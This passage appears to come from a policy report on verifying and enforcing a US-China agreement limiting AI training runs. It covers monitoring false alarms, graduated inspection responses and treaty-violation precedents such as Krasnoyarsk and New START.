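The Soviet Union helped to found the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own weapons programme. Many thousands of people worked on it, yet Western governments learned how large it was only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on whistleblowers. In a closed society, far fewer than one person in a hundred may be willing to speak, and the state may keep the closest watch on those who know most.

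Limits on the largest training runs resemble nuclear safeguards, because both involve scarce equipment that inspectors can count. A rule requiring human approval of strikes is closer to the ban on biological weapons, since a state can use the same equipment to comply or to cheat. Better algorithms would gradually make training limits more like the biological weapons ban, because training would require less equipment for inspectors to find.

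### After a violation

Inspectors would rarely find perfect proof. In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring sometimes misses cheating but never produces a false alarm, whereas real instruments can do both. If there were 100 data centres and each had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm every month, inspectors would get about 12 false alarms a year. Governments would soon destroy the agreement if they treated every alarm as a violation, but they might miss a real violation if they ignored the alarms.

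Baker and colleagues recommend responding in steps. Inspectors would first ask for an explanation, then investigate the site more closely, and then request access that the agreement did not normally allow. In an extreme case, they could demand that the state turn off some or all of its data centres during the investigation. A permanent commission of experts from both countries could settle misunderstandings before politicians became involved.

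Investigators would also have to determine whether a government had ordered the violation or a company had acted alone. An agreement could require each government to report violations on its territory within a set time. Failure to report would then count against the government, as it would on the incident channel.

A state with good evidence of a violation may hesitate to publish it, because doing so could reveal a spy or a secret sensor and make the next violation harder to detect. It could show the evidence privately to its rival, but other countries would then have to take its accusation on trust.

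If the evidence is convincing, the other parties could resume their own forbidden work, impose sanctions, cut off chips, or attack the project. The IAEA refers serious cases to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China could each veto any punishment there, so they would have to enforce the agreement against each other themselves.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research organisation, doubts that Washington would do this. It argues that American governments usually hesitate to confront violators because they want to protect the arms control process, and that they keep to agreements long after their opponents have stopped. Two cases give this view some support. In 1983 the United States discovered a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but Moscow did not admit the violation until 1989. Washington publicly accused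 Russia in 2014 of breaking the treaty on intermediate-range missiles and left it five years later.

Patience was sometimes reasonable, since the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the radar. But the radar took years to build and gave Moscow no quick victory. If a state could train a forbidden model in 18 days, its rivals would need to agree in advance how to respond to a violation.

Inspections can also end without proof of a violation. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* describes how the Biden administration extended New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, for five years in 2021. Russia suspended its participation two years later and kept American inspectors out, while promising to observe the treaty's limits. A state could do the same under an AI agreement, and its rivals would have to decide whether losing access was enough reason to act.

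The simplest punishment would be to resume the race, but this might reward the violator. If inspectors discovered a 180-day training run after 60 days, a compliant state that then began an identical run would finish 60 days behind. It could reduce this disadvantage by keeping chips, engineers and plans ready. But the other state would have reason to do the same, and both could then break out of the agreement sooner.
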